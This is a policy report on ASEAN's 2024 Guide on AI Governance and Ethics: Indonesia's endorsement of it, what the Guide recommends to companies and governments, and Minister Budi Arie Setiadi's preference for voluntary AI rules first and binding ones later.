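# Budi Arie Setiadi, Indonesia and the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics

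## What did ASEAN's digital ministers decide in Singapore in February 2024, and what was Indonesia's part?

The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) endorsed the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (the Guide) at a meeting in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. The Guide is a set of voluntary recommendations for organisations that develop or use artificial intelligence in Southeast Asia. Indonesia, ASEAN's most populous member, was one of the ten states that endorsed it. Budi Arie Setiadi was Indonesia's Minister of Communication and Informatics, responsible for digital affairs, from July 2023 to October 2024. His ministry (Kominfo) dealt with telecommunications, the internet and the government's public communication. It became the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs (Komdigi) in October 2024.

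### Endorsement in a body that works by consensus

ASEAN dates from the Bangkok Declaration of 8 August 1967. It has no parliament that passes laws for its members. Under the ASEAN Charter, members decide by consultation and consensus. In practice, officials don't vote on a draft but revise it until no government objects, so one determined objector can hold it up.

When ministers "endorse" a text, they jointly state that their governments accept it as a common ASEAN position. Endorsement does not make the text law. Parliaments do not ratify it, and a government can later ignore it without breaking a treaty. Outsiders can infer from an endorsement that all ten governments found the wording acceptable, but not which of them drafted it, pushed for it or merely did not object.

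ASEAN's digital ministers act through the yearly ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting (ADGMIN). Civil servants in a lower body, the ASEAN Digital Senior Officials' Meeting (ADGSOM), prepare the ministers' decisions and carry them out. The ministers' meeting predates its current name. Teo (2024), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers’ Meeting*, recalled that when Singapore had last hosted it, eleven years earlier, it was still a meeting of telecommunications and information technology ministers. Josephine Teo, Singapore's Minister for Communications and Information, chaired the 2024 meeting, with Thailand's digital minister, Prasert Jantararuangtong, as vice-chair.

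### Four days in Singapore

Senior officials met first, on 30 and 31 January. The host ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore chairs 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers Meeting* (2024), listed AI governance and a coordinated response to online scams and cyberattacks as priorities for the ministers' talks that followed. The Asia Group, a consultancy, reported in a note to clients, *ASEAN Declaration on AI Policy* (2024), that all ten member states attended, along with China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Timor-Leste and the United States. It thought the non-members' presence added some political weight to ASEAN's decisions.

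The meeting produced two documents, of which ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024) contains the endorsement. Most of its 28 paragraphs cover other subjects, such as data transfers, 5G networks, mobile roaming and a regional computer emergency team. In paragraph 5, the one on AI, the ministers recognised a need for policies that would spur new technologies "in a responsible and secure manner". They endorsed the Guide, which they described as ASEAN's approach to governing and using AI and as a practical tool with worked cases. They also welcomed a recommendation to create a working group on AI governance under ADGSOM, whose first tasks would include generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request.

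The ministers endorsed the finished Guide and welcomed the proposal for a working group.

The ministers went slightly further in ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), which lists seven things the member states agreed to do. In point 1 they agreed to strengthen trust in the region's digital systems by adopting regional guidelines and frameworks, and named the Guide as one of nine examples, alongside others such as ASEAN's model contract clauses for sending data across borders. In point 2 they agreed to work together more closely on technologies such as generative AI, "including through the establishment of" the working group, which was to give guidance on putting AI governance frameworks into practice. Officials set up the group in Phnom Penh in March 2024, according to *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, a page by IMDA, Singapore's media and telecommunications regulator.

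The Declaration cites the Guide but does not include it, although The Asia Group told its clients that it did. The Guide is a separate document, and its status depends on one sentence of endorsement in paragraph 5. Neither the statement nor the Declaration requires any government to write AI rules into national law or sets a date for doing so. ASEAN can aim for something firmer when its members want it. For example, in the same communiqué the ministers welcomed the launch of negotiations on a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, an accord between states that the members hoped to conclude by the end of 2025.

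### How much was settled beforehand

Every page of both documents is stamped "ENDORSED as of 31 January 2023". The year must be a misprint for 2024, since the communiqué refers to workshops held in December 2023. On 31 January 2024 the senior officials were finishing their own two days of talks, and the ministers had not yet met. The stamp carries no name, but most likely the officials or their governments had cleared both texts before the ministers' meeting.

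The wording fits this reading. The ministers thanked Singapore for its "warm hospitality" and "excellent arrangements" in a text stamped before their first session. Point 1 of the Declaration also contains a closing square bracket with no opening one. Negotiators commonly put brackets around wording they have not agreed on, so this one may well be left over from an earlier draft, though it could also be a typing error.

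Governments routinely prepare communiqués in advance, and ministers can reopen them, so none of this makes the ministers' meeting a sham. The ministers also formally adopted the Declaration later than the stamp, on 2 February. In *3rd ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting*, a speech given that morning, Bogdan-Martin (2024), head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, dated their approval of the Guide to the day before. The stamp does affect where to look for influence. A government that wanted different wording on AI would have had to get it through its officials in the preceding weeks and months, because there was probably little left to draft by the time a minister could take the floor in Singapore.

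### Indonesia's preparations

Indonesia's recorded preparations took place through its relations with Singapore, the host. On 25 October 2023, officials from the two countries met in Jakarta for the ninth session of a joint committee on information and communication. Mira Tayyiba, secretary-general of Kominfo and so its senior civil servant, described the meeting publicly. ANTARA's *Indonesia, Singapore discuss 6 digital transformation issues* (2023) reported that the six subjects were a memorandum of understanding, a digital road map, data protection, the digital economy, digital infrastructure and media, with AI not listed separately.

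On a Friday in late 2023, Setiadi received Singapore's ambassador, Kwok Fook Seng, at the ministry, partly to prepare for ADGMIN, which Singapore then planned for January. ANTARA (2023), Indonesia's national news agency, quoted Setiadi as calling the digital economy "a necessity" that required a lot of cooperation, including on personal data protection. The trade publication OpenGov Asia also covered the visit. Setiadi raised personal data, data security, the digital economy and harmful content, and was invited to the Singapore meeting. The ambassador raised a scheme to link the digital economy with the green economy.

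Setiadi's list does not mention AI, although it includes the related topics of data protection and harmful content. He may still have been interested in the Guide, since a short news report leaves things out. But his only documented step towards the February meeting does not show whether he had a position on it.

ANTARA also reported a projection from that conversation that ASEAN's digital economy could reach Rp2 thousand trillion, about US$126 billion, by 2030. In Singapore, however, Tayyiba said the framework agreement could double the region's digital economy from US$1 trillion to US$2 trillion by the same year (ANTARA, 2024). Her figure is about sixteen times as large, and a mix-up between rupiah and dollars could plausibly explain the difference.

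The memorandum under discussion in October was ready by the end of January. MDDI announced that the two ministries had signed it during the senior officials' meeting and would exchange it on 1 February, the first day of ADGMIN. MDDI described its purpose as closer cooperation on digital solutions and digital innovation. Kominfo (2024) reported memoranda with both Singapore and Thailand in the February issue of its magazine and listed data and capacity building as their subjects. These memoranda were bilateral and separate from ASEAN's decisions on AI.

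Neither ministry named the signatories in its account. Because the meeting was one of officials, a senior civil servant could plausibly have signed for Indonesia. But a minister can sign such a document in advance and leave his staff to exchange it, so Setiadi may have signed it himself.

### Who spoke for Indonesia

Tayyiba spoke for Indonesia in Singapore. On 1 February she told the meeting that an inclusive digital ASEAN would take endurance and "steadfast collaboration". She listed what Indonesia had done at home: a satellite launched in 2023 to connect remote areas, a 2022 personal data protection law, a revised electronic transactions law with protection for children online, and a national digital strategy to 2045. She also represented Indonesia in the sessions with outside partners. She asked Japan for closer cooperation in telecommunications, and OpenGov Asia reported that a director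 from the foreign ministry and the head of Kominfo's international cooperation centre accompanied her to the session with the ITU. She said the Americans had shown great interest in Indonesia's introduction of 5G in talks on the margins of the meeting.

Kominfo reported that Tayyiba briefly described the government's steps on emerging technologies, including AI, in terms of both their potential and their risks. Neither Kominfo nor ANTARA reported any remark by her on the Guide itself. Both wrote more about the five prizes that Indonesian start-ups won at the ASEAN Digital Awards, and ANTARA (2024) devoted a whole report to her comments on them. A few days later, Setiadi's deputy, Nezar Patria, presented Kominfo's new circular on AI ethics at a UNESCO forum in Slovenia.

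Setiadi was in Indonesia on both days of the ministers' meeting, taking part in Kominfo's campaign for a peaceful general election on 14 February. On Thursday 1 February, according to the ministry's magazine, he led young voters in a public declaration for peaceful elections in Makassar, on the island of Sulawesi. On Friday 2 February he opened the ministry's table tennis championship in South Jakarta, part of the same campaign. He could just about have travelled to Singapore between the two events, but neither Kominfo's nor ANTARA's coverage places him there or quotes any message from him to the meeting.

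Two statements suggest otherwise. RNK's *Minister of Posts and Telecommunications attends the 4th ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting* (2024), a Cambodian broadcaster's report, describes "the Ministers of ASEAN Member States" as attending. Tayyiba herself told reporters that each country was represented by its minister in charge of digital affairs. Both statements read more naturally as general descriptions of the meeting than as records of who attended. Tayyiba, who was acting as Indonesia's spokeswoman, did not mention Setiadi.

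Reports of other countries' ministers attending are easier to find. RNK reported that Cambodia's minister, Chea Vandeth, led its delegation. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, represented his country, according to Selangor Journal's *Asean must seriously address challenges that undermine trust in digital systems* (2024). The Star's *Brunei’s digital initiatives outlined at regional meet* (2024) reported that Brunei's minister for communications attended in person. Kominfo's magazine reported on Setiadi's attendance at a table tennis final, so it would very likely have covered the Singapore meeting if he had gone.

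Tayyiba therefore probably led the delegation, although Kominfo did not give her that title. A secretary-general can convey a government's consent as well as a minister can, so Indonesia's agreement to the Guide counted the same whichever of them represented it. The endorsement was an act of the Indonesian state within ASEAN, and there is no record of Setiadi speaking for Indonesia at the meeting.

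## What does the ASEAN guide ask of companies and governments?

The Guide is mainly a manual for companies. Most of its 80-odd pages cover how an organisation should test, supervise and explain an AI system, and two short chapters contain recommendations for governments.

ASEAN addressed the Guide to organisations that design, develop or deploy "traditional" AI in "commercial and non-military or dual-use applications". Traditional AI sorts, predicts or recommends, as a bank's fraud detector does. The term excludes chatbots that write essays. The Guide's list of definitions omits the term, which ASEAN (2025) defined only in the Expanded Guide, the later supplement on generative AI. The Guide excludes purely military systems. Whether it covers dual-use technology (which has both civilian and military uses) is unclear, because the "non-" could apply to "dual-use" as well.

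The Guide is voluntary and does not change existing law. An Indonesian company must comply with the 2022 personal data protection law whether or not it follows the Guide. In a bulletin for companies, ASEAN (2024) called the Guide "business-friendly".

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics distinguishes developers, who build a system, from deployers, who use it. One company can be both. Most of the advice is for deployers. It advises those that buy a system from someone else to specify in the contract what information the developer must provide.

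### Seven principles

- Transparency and explainability: deployers tell people when an AI system is in use, what data it uses and why, and explain its decisions in terms those people understand.
- Fairness and equity: deployers test systems regularly for bias and correct them, so that automated decisions do not worsen existing discrimination.
- Security and safety: organisations reduce known risks before deployment, make sure that a human can step in or the system can shut down safely, and protect it against attacks.
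- Human-centricity: AI should benefit people, and designers should not exploit vulnerable users or trick anyone into choices they would not otherwise make.
- Privacy and data governance: organisations collect only the personal data they need, on a proper legal basis, and control who can see it.
- Accountability and integrity: the deployer answers for the system's decisions and for its compliance with the law, and records and corrects errors.
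- Robustness and reliability: the system gives consistent results and copes with faulty input and changing conditions.

The ASEAN guide allows exceptions. A bank need not reveal how its fraud detector works, because criminals would use the information. If nobody can explain how a model works internally, the deployer can instead explain the effects of its decisions, or document that the model gives the same result each time in the same situation.

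### From principles to procedures

These principles are too general to guide an engineer's daily work, so the drafters added a four-part framework covering internal governance, human involvement, operations and communication.

Internal governance means deciding who in the organisation is responsible for what. ASEAN suggests a central body, such as an ethics board, with members from several disciplines, and a way to refer riskier systems to more senior people. At Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate and one of six organisations the Guide uses as examples, a management committee vets all AI-related decisions. Singapore's government lets teams building its own language-model products experiment without permission, but a central group must approve each product before outside users test it and again before full release. The Guide says a small company may lack the staff for a board and can focus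 on the risks instead.

Operations management covers five stages of an AI system: defining the problem, collecting data, modelling, analysing the results, and deployment with monitoring. The risk assessment comes before any data collection. The data should represent the people the system will serve, and the guide lists six kinds of bias to look for. One is proxy bias, where a developer leaves race out of the data but a variable correlated with race has much the same effect. Developers should avoid using characteristics such as gender or ethnicity to drive decisions, but the guide encourages them to use these characteristics to check whether the outcomes are unfair. Before release, the organisation should test the system on faulty and unexpected input and compare its results across demographic groups. After release, it should watch for drift, a loss of accuracy as real-world data move away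 from the training data, and retrain the model when necessary.

Under the guide's recommendations on communication, deployers should disclose that they use AI, set up a channel for complaints, and let a human review fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Explanations can be simple. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. Whether customers should be able to opt out depends on the possible harm, whether the company can reverse a decision, and how hard it would be to run a second system alongside the AI. Employers should train staff to work with AI and try to redesign jobs before making people redundant.

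### Choosing the level of human involvement

The guide's part on human involvement is the most like a step-by-step decision procedure. A company first states what it wants the AI system to achieve and checks that aim against the guide's principles, its own values and the norms of each country where it operates. It then estimates how likely the system is to harm people and how severe the harm would be.

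The ASEAN guide gives no formula or numerical threshold for either estimate. The meaning of "harm" varies with the sector, so the company has to work it out. It considers how many people the system could affect, what a bad outcome would do to their lives, livelihoods and privacy, whether markets could suffer, and whether the damage would last. An error is more likely to count as severe in a hospital than in an online shop. The guide also encourages special attention to vulnerable and marginalised groups.

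The two estimates place the system in one of four boxes, from low severity and low probability to high severity and high probability. Systems that are low on both carry minimal risk and may run with little human intervention. Medium-risk systems need either full or supervisory human control, depending on the system and the industry. People should control high-risk systems closely enough that the AI cannot make a dangerous decision by itself. The company then picks one of three levels of involvement:

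| Level | Who decides | Example in the Guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI recommends, and a person makes the decision | A doctor considers a predicted condition but makes the diagnosis |
| Human-over-the-loop | The AI acts, while a person monitors it and can take over or change its settings | A driver keeps hands on the wheel of a self-driving car |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI acts, with no human override | An algorithm recommends products to shoppers |

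The guide is inconsistent about systems that are high on only one of severity and probability of harm. It defines high risk as high severity "and/or" high probability of harm. Read literally, that covers three of the four possible combinations and leaves none for medium risk. But the guide's general advice to keep a human in the loop applies to systems that are high on both. A shop whose product recommendations are often wrong would count as high-risk under the definition, although the guide uses product recommendation as an example of AI that can run without a human. Severity therefore seems to matter more than probability, and a company facing a rare but grave harm has to use its own judgment.

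Feasibility also matters, since nobody can approve each transaction in high-speed trading. Even where human approval is feasible, a reviewer who has seen the system get hundreds of cases right may approve the next one out of habit and miss an error, a tendency known as automation bias. The reviewer therefore needs to understand the reasons for a recommendation and take the time to check it. The company should document the whole assessment and revisit it as the system and its risks change.

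Companies had used this method before ASEAN adopted it. Computer Weekly reported that Singapore's DBS Bank considered the same grid for a model that detects money laundering and chose human-over-the-loop.

### Gojek's promotions, from start to finish

Gojek, a Jakarta company whose app offers more than 20 services, is the only Indonesian organisation among the six. The ASEAN guide describes how Gojek uses AI to decide which customers receive promotions. Gojek uses the model to find people who would use the app noticeably more if they had an incentive, and to estimate the cost of the campaign, because the budget is limited.

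Gojek divides responsibility between two groups. Data scientists build the model, retrain it weekly and propose how to divide customers between the regular campaign and experiments. Campaign managers design the discounts, set the budgets and tell the data scientists when they notice a change in the model's performance.

The published case does not cover the choice of human involvement, so the assessment in the next two paragraphs was constructed for this report. It draws partly on two examples in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), earlier guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC).

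If the model makes a mistake, a customer misses a discount or receives a useless one, and may get a better offer the following week. Such mistakes could be common, but their severity is low. For an online shop that recommends food, PDPC considered human-out-of-the-loop appropriate because customers still decide whether to buy. The ride-hailing company Grab chose the same level of human involvement for matching drivers with passengers. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute, too many for people to review, and a poor match seldom puts anyone in danger.

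Gojek could likewise let the model assign individual promotions without review while its campaign managers supervise the overall campaign. If it used the same customer data to decide on loans, a person should make or at least supervise each decision, because a wrongful refusal can damage someone's livelihood.

In the documented case, Gojek tests each model on a fixed set of data before deploying it and compares the results with benchmarks. No customers are exposed to a bad version during these tests. Gojek deploys the model only if the variation in its results stays within a threshold. It then tracks the model's performance in live use and treats falling accuracy as a possible sign of drift. The case does not mention comparing results across demographic groups, which ASEAN recommends before deployment. Gojek could do this by checking, for example, whether women systematically receive fewer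 discounts than men.

Customers give feedback mainly by using or ignoring promotions, and the data scientists and campaign managers draw on the resulting figures when choosing between versions of the model. A company that followed the whole framework would also tell customers that AI selects the offers and give them somewhere to complain. The case mentions neither. It documents sound engineering but contains little about fairness or openness towards customers.

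### Recommendations to governments

ASEAN makes five recommendations to national governments. Most concern economic support and skills, and they do not include an AI law, a regulator or a ban.

| Recommendation | What a government such as Indonesia's would do |
| --- | --- |
| Train workers | Support courses for people who operate, maintain or build AI, update curricula with companies' help, and retrain workers whose jobs disappear |
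| Support AI businesses | Release selected government data, offer grants and investment incentives, and arrange data transfers with other countries |
| Invest in research | Fund scholarships, computing facilities and sandboxes, which are controlled settings for trying out new systems |
| Promote governance tools | Subsidise training in software that tests AI for bias or records how developers built it |
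| Inform the public | Teach people how AI works and how to check sources, and disclose the use of chatbots in public services |

Kominfo would have needed the education, employment and research authorities to help with all this, and much of the programme costs money. The guide also recommends that governments make their data protection rules consistent with their AI governance, including the grounds on which companies may train AI on personal data. Indonesia would have to work out what its 2022 data protection law means for AI developers.

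At the regional level, the Guide proposes the working group whose creation the ministers welcomed in Singapore. It also proposes a version of the Guide adapted for generative AI and a compendium of companies' practices. Indonesia would send a representative to the group, help write the new guidance and find companies willing to describe their practices. The group could develop regional tools, advise governments on training and start-ups, and suggest updates to the Guide, but it would have no power to instruct member states.

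### The debt to Singapore

The method came largely from Singapore. PDPC published its framework in 2019 and revised it in January 2020. The revised edition has the same four parts as the Guide, with the same titles in the same order. It also has the same grid of probability and severity and the same three levels of human involvement. Some passages match almost word for word, including the remark about high-speed trading and the example of a debt 15% lower. ASEAN acknowledged adapting the risk questionnaire at the back of the Guide from a companion document to Singapore's framework. Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics* also describes the two texts as similar in substance.

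The overlap has a simple explanation: IMDA led the Guide's development, and Singaporean law designates IMDA as the PDPC.

The ASEAN guide is broader than PDPC's version, which had only two guiding principles, that AI decisions should be explainable, transparent and fair and that AI should be human-centric. PDPC deliberately avoided writing a new ethical code. The ASEAN guide also draws on UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's guidelines for trustworthy AI. It adds the three risk levels, questions for each stage of a system's life and the chapters for governments.

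Companies saw the text before the ministers endorsed it. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023), Meta, IBM and Google were among those that received a confidential draft for comment. An IBM executive welcomed that the draft was close to a voluntary American framework. Teo thanked every member state for contributing, but the Guide does not attribute any passage to a particular government. The only clearly Indonesian material in it is Gojek's case and a mention of the 2022 data protection law, while three of the six cases come from Singapore.

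### Omissions, above all on generative AI

The Guide does not class any use of AI as unacceptable regardless of safeguards. Reuters had noted the same of the draft, contrasting it with the EU's AI Act. The Guide advises deployers and developers to divide liability by contract, but does not otherwise settle who should pay when an AI system causes harm.

The guide covers generative AI in less than three pages, in its chapter on regional recommendations. It lists six risks: convincing errors, disinformation, deepfakes and impersonation, copyright infringement, leaks of private or confidential data, and bias inherited from training data. In response, it mostly proposes further work, including a scheme for sharing responsibility among the parties involved, guidelines for developers, and ways of marking AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks.

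The Guide covers only traditional AI, but its most practical advice for a company about to launch a chatbot in February 2024 was in the Singapore government's case, which is about language models. Singapore's officials treat a product as riskier if it retrieves facts than if it helps with wording, and riskier if the public uses it than if only staff do. For public products, they recommend testing with hostile prompts and limiting how many queries a user can send. They also want every product to remind users to check its output.

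The 2024 text has no section on the dangers of the most advanced models or on research into keeping AI aligned with human intentions. ASEAN added headings on both in the Expanded Guide. The 2024 text also lacks specific guidance on AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Singapore published a separate framework for agents in January 2026 and updated it in May, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

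## Did Setiadi want voluntary or binding AI rules?

Setiadi wanted voluntary AI rules for Indonesia first and binding ones later. He announced that sequence in December 2023, when he launched his ministry's circular on AI ethics, and in April 2024 he said binding rules were still being prepared. It is unknown whether he wanted ASEAN's rules to be binding. There is no known statement by him on the Guide, although his deputy, Nezar Patria, commented on it within days of the Singapore meeting.

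### A circular for AI businesses

Setiadi signed Circular Letter No. 9 of 2023 on 19 December 2023, six weeks before ASEAN's digital ministers met. It addresses companies in the official business category for AI-based programming, and public and private operators of electronic systems, from government agencies to online platforms. The law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners (2024) pointed out to its clients in *The Resurgence of Artificial Intelligence* that a circular letter is not a recognised form of regulation in Indonesia. But companies in the AI programming category already had one binding duty under a 2021 ministerial regulation, which was to write and apply an internal policy on data and AI ethics. The circular gave them an idea of what to put in it.

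The circular, as printed in the technology magazine InfoKomputer, lists nine values, followed by rules on applying them and responsibilities. Under the circular, companies and operators should protect the public when they use data, prevent racism and other harm to people, and pay attention to risk and crisis management. Developers should share information about their technology so that it does not harm users, the ministry or the public. The government, operators and users should watch for misuse, but the circular puts no particular body in charge.

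The strictest responsibility in the circular is that operators should make sure AI does not determine policy or take decisions "concerning humanity", a phrase it does not define. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners understood this to mean that AI must not be the "sole determinant" of decisions about people's livelihoods, which would allow AI to make recommendations as long as a person decided. The Indonesian text has no word for "sole", so a literal reading is stricter.

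Either way, a hospital could not leave a diagnosis to a machine, and the Guide would lead to the same result. But the circular has nothing like the Guide's three levels of human involvement.

### Nine values and seven principles

| Principle in the Guide | Closest value in the circular | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency | The circular covers the data used, not the reasons for a decision |
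| Fairness and equity | Inclusivity; accessibility | The circular adds equal access to AI services; the Guide adds tests for bias |
| Security and safety | Security | The circular concentrates on users and their data; the Guide also covers safe shutdown |
| Human-centricity | Humanity | The circular names human rights, religious belief and freedom of opinion |
| Privacy and data governance | Personal data protection | The circular mainly refers to existing law |
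| Accountability and integrity | Credibility and accountability | The circular concentrates on information that AI generates |
| Robustness and reliability | None | The circular requires only that AI-generated information be trustworthy |
| None | Sustainable development and environment | Operators consider effects on people, nature and other living beings |
| None | Intellectual property | AI must respect existing intellectual property law |

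The value on intellectual property adds less than it seems to. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners listed three questions that Indonesian law did not clearly answer: whether developers may train AI on other people's works, who counts as the author of what the AI produces, and who owns it. A company that promised to obey existing law would still not know the answers to these questions. The Guide lists copyright infringement among the risks of generative AI, but none of its principles covers it.

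The biggest difference is that the Guide gives companies steps for managing risks, while the circular says only that they should manage them. Indonesian companies could therefore use the circular for values and the Guide for procedure.

The similarity between the circular and the Guide does not show that one influenced the other, because they had common sources. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the November issue of the ministry's magazine Kominfo Next, Nezar named UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics as a reference for Indonesia's policy and cited Singapore's framework as an example. The Guide draws on both. The magazine also listed democracy among the draft circular's principles, but democracy is not one of the nine values in the final version.

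The circular and the Guide were also close in time. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) cites a copy of the Guide whose file name appears to include the date 20 December 2023, one day after Setiadi signed the circular. Kominfo's officials could have seen earlier drafts of the Guide, so Indonesia may have borrowed from them.

### Setiadi at the launch

Setiadi presented the circular at a press conference in Jakarta on 22 December. He said it was a guideline without legal force, but that AI developers and users were still subject to existing law, in particular the electronic information and transactions law and the 2022 personal data protection law. VOI's *Kominfo Officially Issues Ministerial Circular On Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2023) reported that he also expected foreign platforms operating in Indonesia, such as Meta and Google, to follow the circular's ethical guidelines.

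Setiadi gave both economic and protective reasons for governing AI. Antara (2023) reported his forecast that AI could add up to US$1 trillion to the region's output by 2030, including US$366 billion from Indonesia. He also mentioned bias and the loss of jobs to automation.

Setiadi called the circular a "bridge" to a more comprehensive AI law. He wanted binding rules because they would give legal certainty to people who develop and use AI. InfoKomputer quoted him as saying that the ministry would soon begin preparing binding regulation, but VOI's *After The SE, Kominfo Working On AI Regulations That Are Legally Binding* reported him as saying that the ministry was already drafting it.

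He gave mostly practical reasons for the delay. A law needs the consent of the House of Representatives, and Indonesia was about to hold elections. The ministry would wait for the new parliament and then propose the law for the national legislative programme, the list of bills that parliament plans to consider. He also wanted to see how the technology developed in society. Nothing he said at the launch suggests that he preferred voluntary rules in principle.

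Kominfo's officials thought the circular could have some legal effect in the meantime. According to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, one senior official pointed to Article 40A of the amended electronic transactions law, which lets the government order operators to adjust their systems. The ministry could use that power if a company ignored the ethical requirements.

Nezar suggested another route in January 2024. In InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Sebut Surat Edaran Tata Kelola AI Jadi Pelengkap UU ITE PDP* (2024), he argued that respecting the circular's values would "blunt" a judge's gavel in a case under another law, making the ruling more lenient, while breaching them would make it harsher. Both routes depend on someone else's discretion, so a company could not know in advance whether the ministry would issue an order or whether a judge would consider the circular.

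### Setiadi's statements in 2024

Setiadi made his clearest statement of the year in April, when VOI's *Kominfo Explores RAM To Create AI Governance Regulations In Indonesia* reported that the government was preparing regulations on AI governance and would draw on good practice abroad. The government would also use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, a set of questions about a country's laws, society, economy, science and infrastructure. Setiadi had met Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, and asked for advice from Blair's institute on suitable AI regulations.

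Setiadi spoke of rules differently when he met China's vice minister of industry and information technology, Shan Zhongde, in Geneva on 27 May. According to Rizal (2024), he told Shan that Indonesia already had a code of ethics for using AI, presumably the circular. As far as the report shows, he did not mention the stricter rules Indonesia planned, which is unsurprising because he was looking for partners. He presented AI as a way for Indonesia to avoid the middle-income trap, in which a country's growth stalls before it becomes rich, and hoped that China would support digitalisation in remote areas.

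Setiadi met Gabriela Ramos, a UNESCO assistant director-general, after UNESCO and Kominfo launched the readiness assessment in late May. VOI's *UNESCO Hopes Indonesia To Host Global Forum* (2024) reported that he wanted developing countries to take part in the world's technology supply chain, not just use its products. Ramos talked about governance and ethics, and hoped that Indonesia would host UNESCO's next global forum on AI ethics in 2025. At a separate UNESCO workshop for regulators, Setiadi called for inclusive and fair governance of digital platforms, according to OpenGov Asia's *Elevating Indonesia's Digital Governance with UNESCO Support* (2024). Platform governance overlaps with AI governance, but it mainly concerns how online services handle users' posts.

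Other speeches were about using AI. At an AI seminar in Bali on 15 June, he urged businesses to adopt AI and workers to learn new skills, citing a projection that AI would threaten 83 million jobs and create 69 million. On 24 September he spoke at the ASEAN Cyber Resilience Forum in Jakarta, where he could easily have brought up the Guide. IndoConnect (2024) reported that he praised AI as a tool for detecting cyberattacks and gave examples from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Its report mentions neither the Guide nor any AI rules.

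The ministry's comment on the Guide came from Nezar, who told the UNESCO forum in Slovenia in February that the Guide's principles were consistent with Indonesia's commitments, according to InfoKomputer's *Indonesia Dorong Pendekatan Inklusif dalam Tata Kelola AI Global* (2024). Nezar was speaking for the ministry that Setiadi led, so Setiadi probably had no strong objection to the Guide, but the comment doesn't show that he championed it.

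### Why the ministry started with voluntary rules

DataGuidance's *Indonesia* (2024) quoted Nezar as saying on 6 March 2024 that Indonesia had no special AI regulations yet but that existing policies already covered the effects of AI. He called the ministry's approach "horizontal and vertical", and Setiadi used the same terms in April. The horizontal part is the rules that apply to every sector: the electronic transactions law, the data protection law and the circular. Under the vertical part, authorities in fields such as finance, health and education can add their own rules.

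Indonesia's financial regulator, for example, issued an AI code of conduct for financial technology companies at almost the same time as the circular. An online lender would look to the data protection law for its duties on customer data, to the circular for general values and to the regulator's code for the use of AI in finance.

Two of the three horizontal instruments are binding laws, so this approach is not a case for leaving AI unregulated. Nezar argued that Indonesia could begin with soft guidance because it already had binding rules to fall back on. That works fairly well for leaked personal data, but less well for the ownership of AI-generated images or for a model that treats applicants unfairly without breaking any data rule.

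A Kominfo representative gave other reasons on 4 June 2024 at the ASEAN Economic Community Dialogue in Jakarta, a business event that the ASEAN Secretariat organised with Microsoft as its "knowledge partner". ASEAN did not name the speaker in its bulletin, and reported the remarks together with those of a representative of MyDigital, a Malaysian government body. The two said that most member states had chosen voluntary rules because governments were still learning how widely AI was used in different sectors and had few staff with expertise in it.

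Figures in Fong's study suggest that the shortage in Indonesia was indeed mainly on the government's side. In a survey by the technology company Cisco, 71% of Indonesian organisations considered themselves fully or moderately prepared for AI, against 48% in Singapore, but Singapore was well ahead of Indonesia on an index of government readiness. However, Cisco surveyed only organisations with at least 500 employees, and they rated themselves.

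On 2 October, in the last weeks of Setiadi's term, Nezar also said that neither the circular nor a future law should hold back innovation, according to InfoKomputer's *Kominfo Pastikan Penyusunan Regulasi AI Utamakan Prinsip Inovasi* (2024).

### The case against a voluntary regional guide

Governments that endorsed the Guide have no duty to promote it at home, count the companies that follow it or report to the other members, so its results depend on each government's willingness to act on it. In *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, the US-ASEAN Business Council praised the light-touch approach as pragmatic, but expected the Guide's effect to depend on how closely members referred to it in their national strategies.

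The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, is binding on companies and member states. It bans some practices and imposes obligations on high-risk systems.

Fong, an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore, thought the lighter approach suited the region better because ASEAN has no central legislature and its members differ greatly in their ability to regulate. She cited World Bank rankings from 2021, on a scale from 0 to 100, in which ASEAN's high-income members averaged 89 for rule of law and 91 for regulatory quality, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were all below 50 on both. A shared law strict enough to matter in Singapore might not be enforced in Myanmar. Fong also worried about small companies, which pay more per employee to comply with rules than large ones do. But she warned that a voluntary guide's flexibility could make it ineffective, and she wanted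 legislation on crimes committed with AI.

The lack of a legislature is the weaker part of this defence, since ASEAN's members can bind themselves by agreement, as they were trying to do for the digital economy. Their unequal capacity is a better reason not to copy the EU's detailed duties, but it hardly explains the absence of reporting. A government with few AI specialists could still send the other members a short yearly report on what it had done. Fong proposed something similar when she suggested that ASEAN's new working group set milestones and track members' progress.

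Rules can be binding without being detailed. Business representatives at the June dialogue recommended regulation based on principles, and ASEAN's bulletin gave the EU's data protection regulation as a model. That regulation is binding, but it leaves companies some room to decide how to comply.

### A voluntary guide for ASEAN and a binding law for Indonesia

Indonesia could support the Guide and plan a binding law without contradicting itself. The Guide does not change national law, so any member can adopt stricter rules. Fong expected members to differ in how binding they made its recommendations. Common voluntary principles could even help a country that legislates, if companies in neighbouring countries already do what its law requires. A binding ASEAN text might have settled some of Indonesia's choices before its parliament had debated them.

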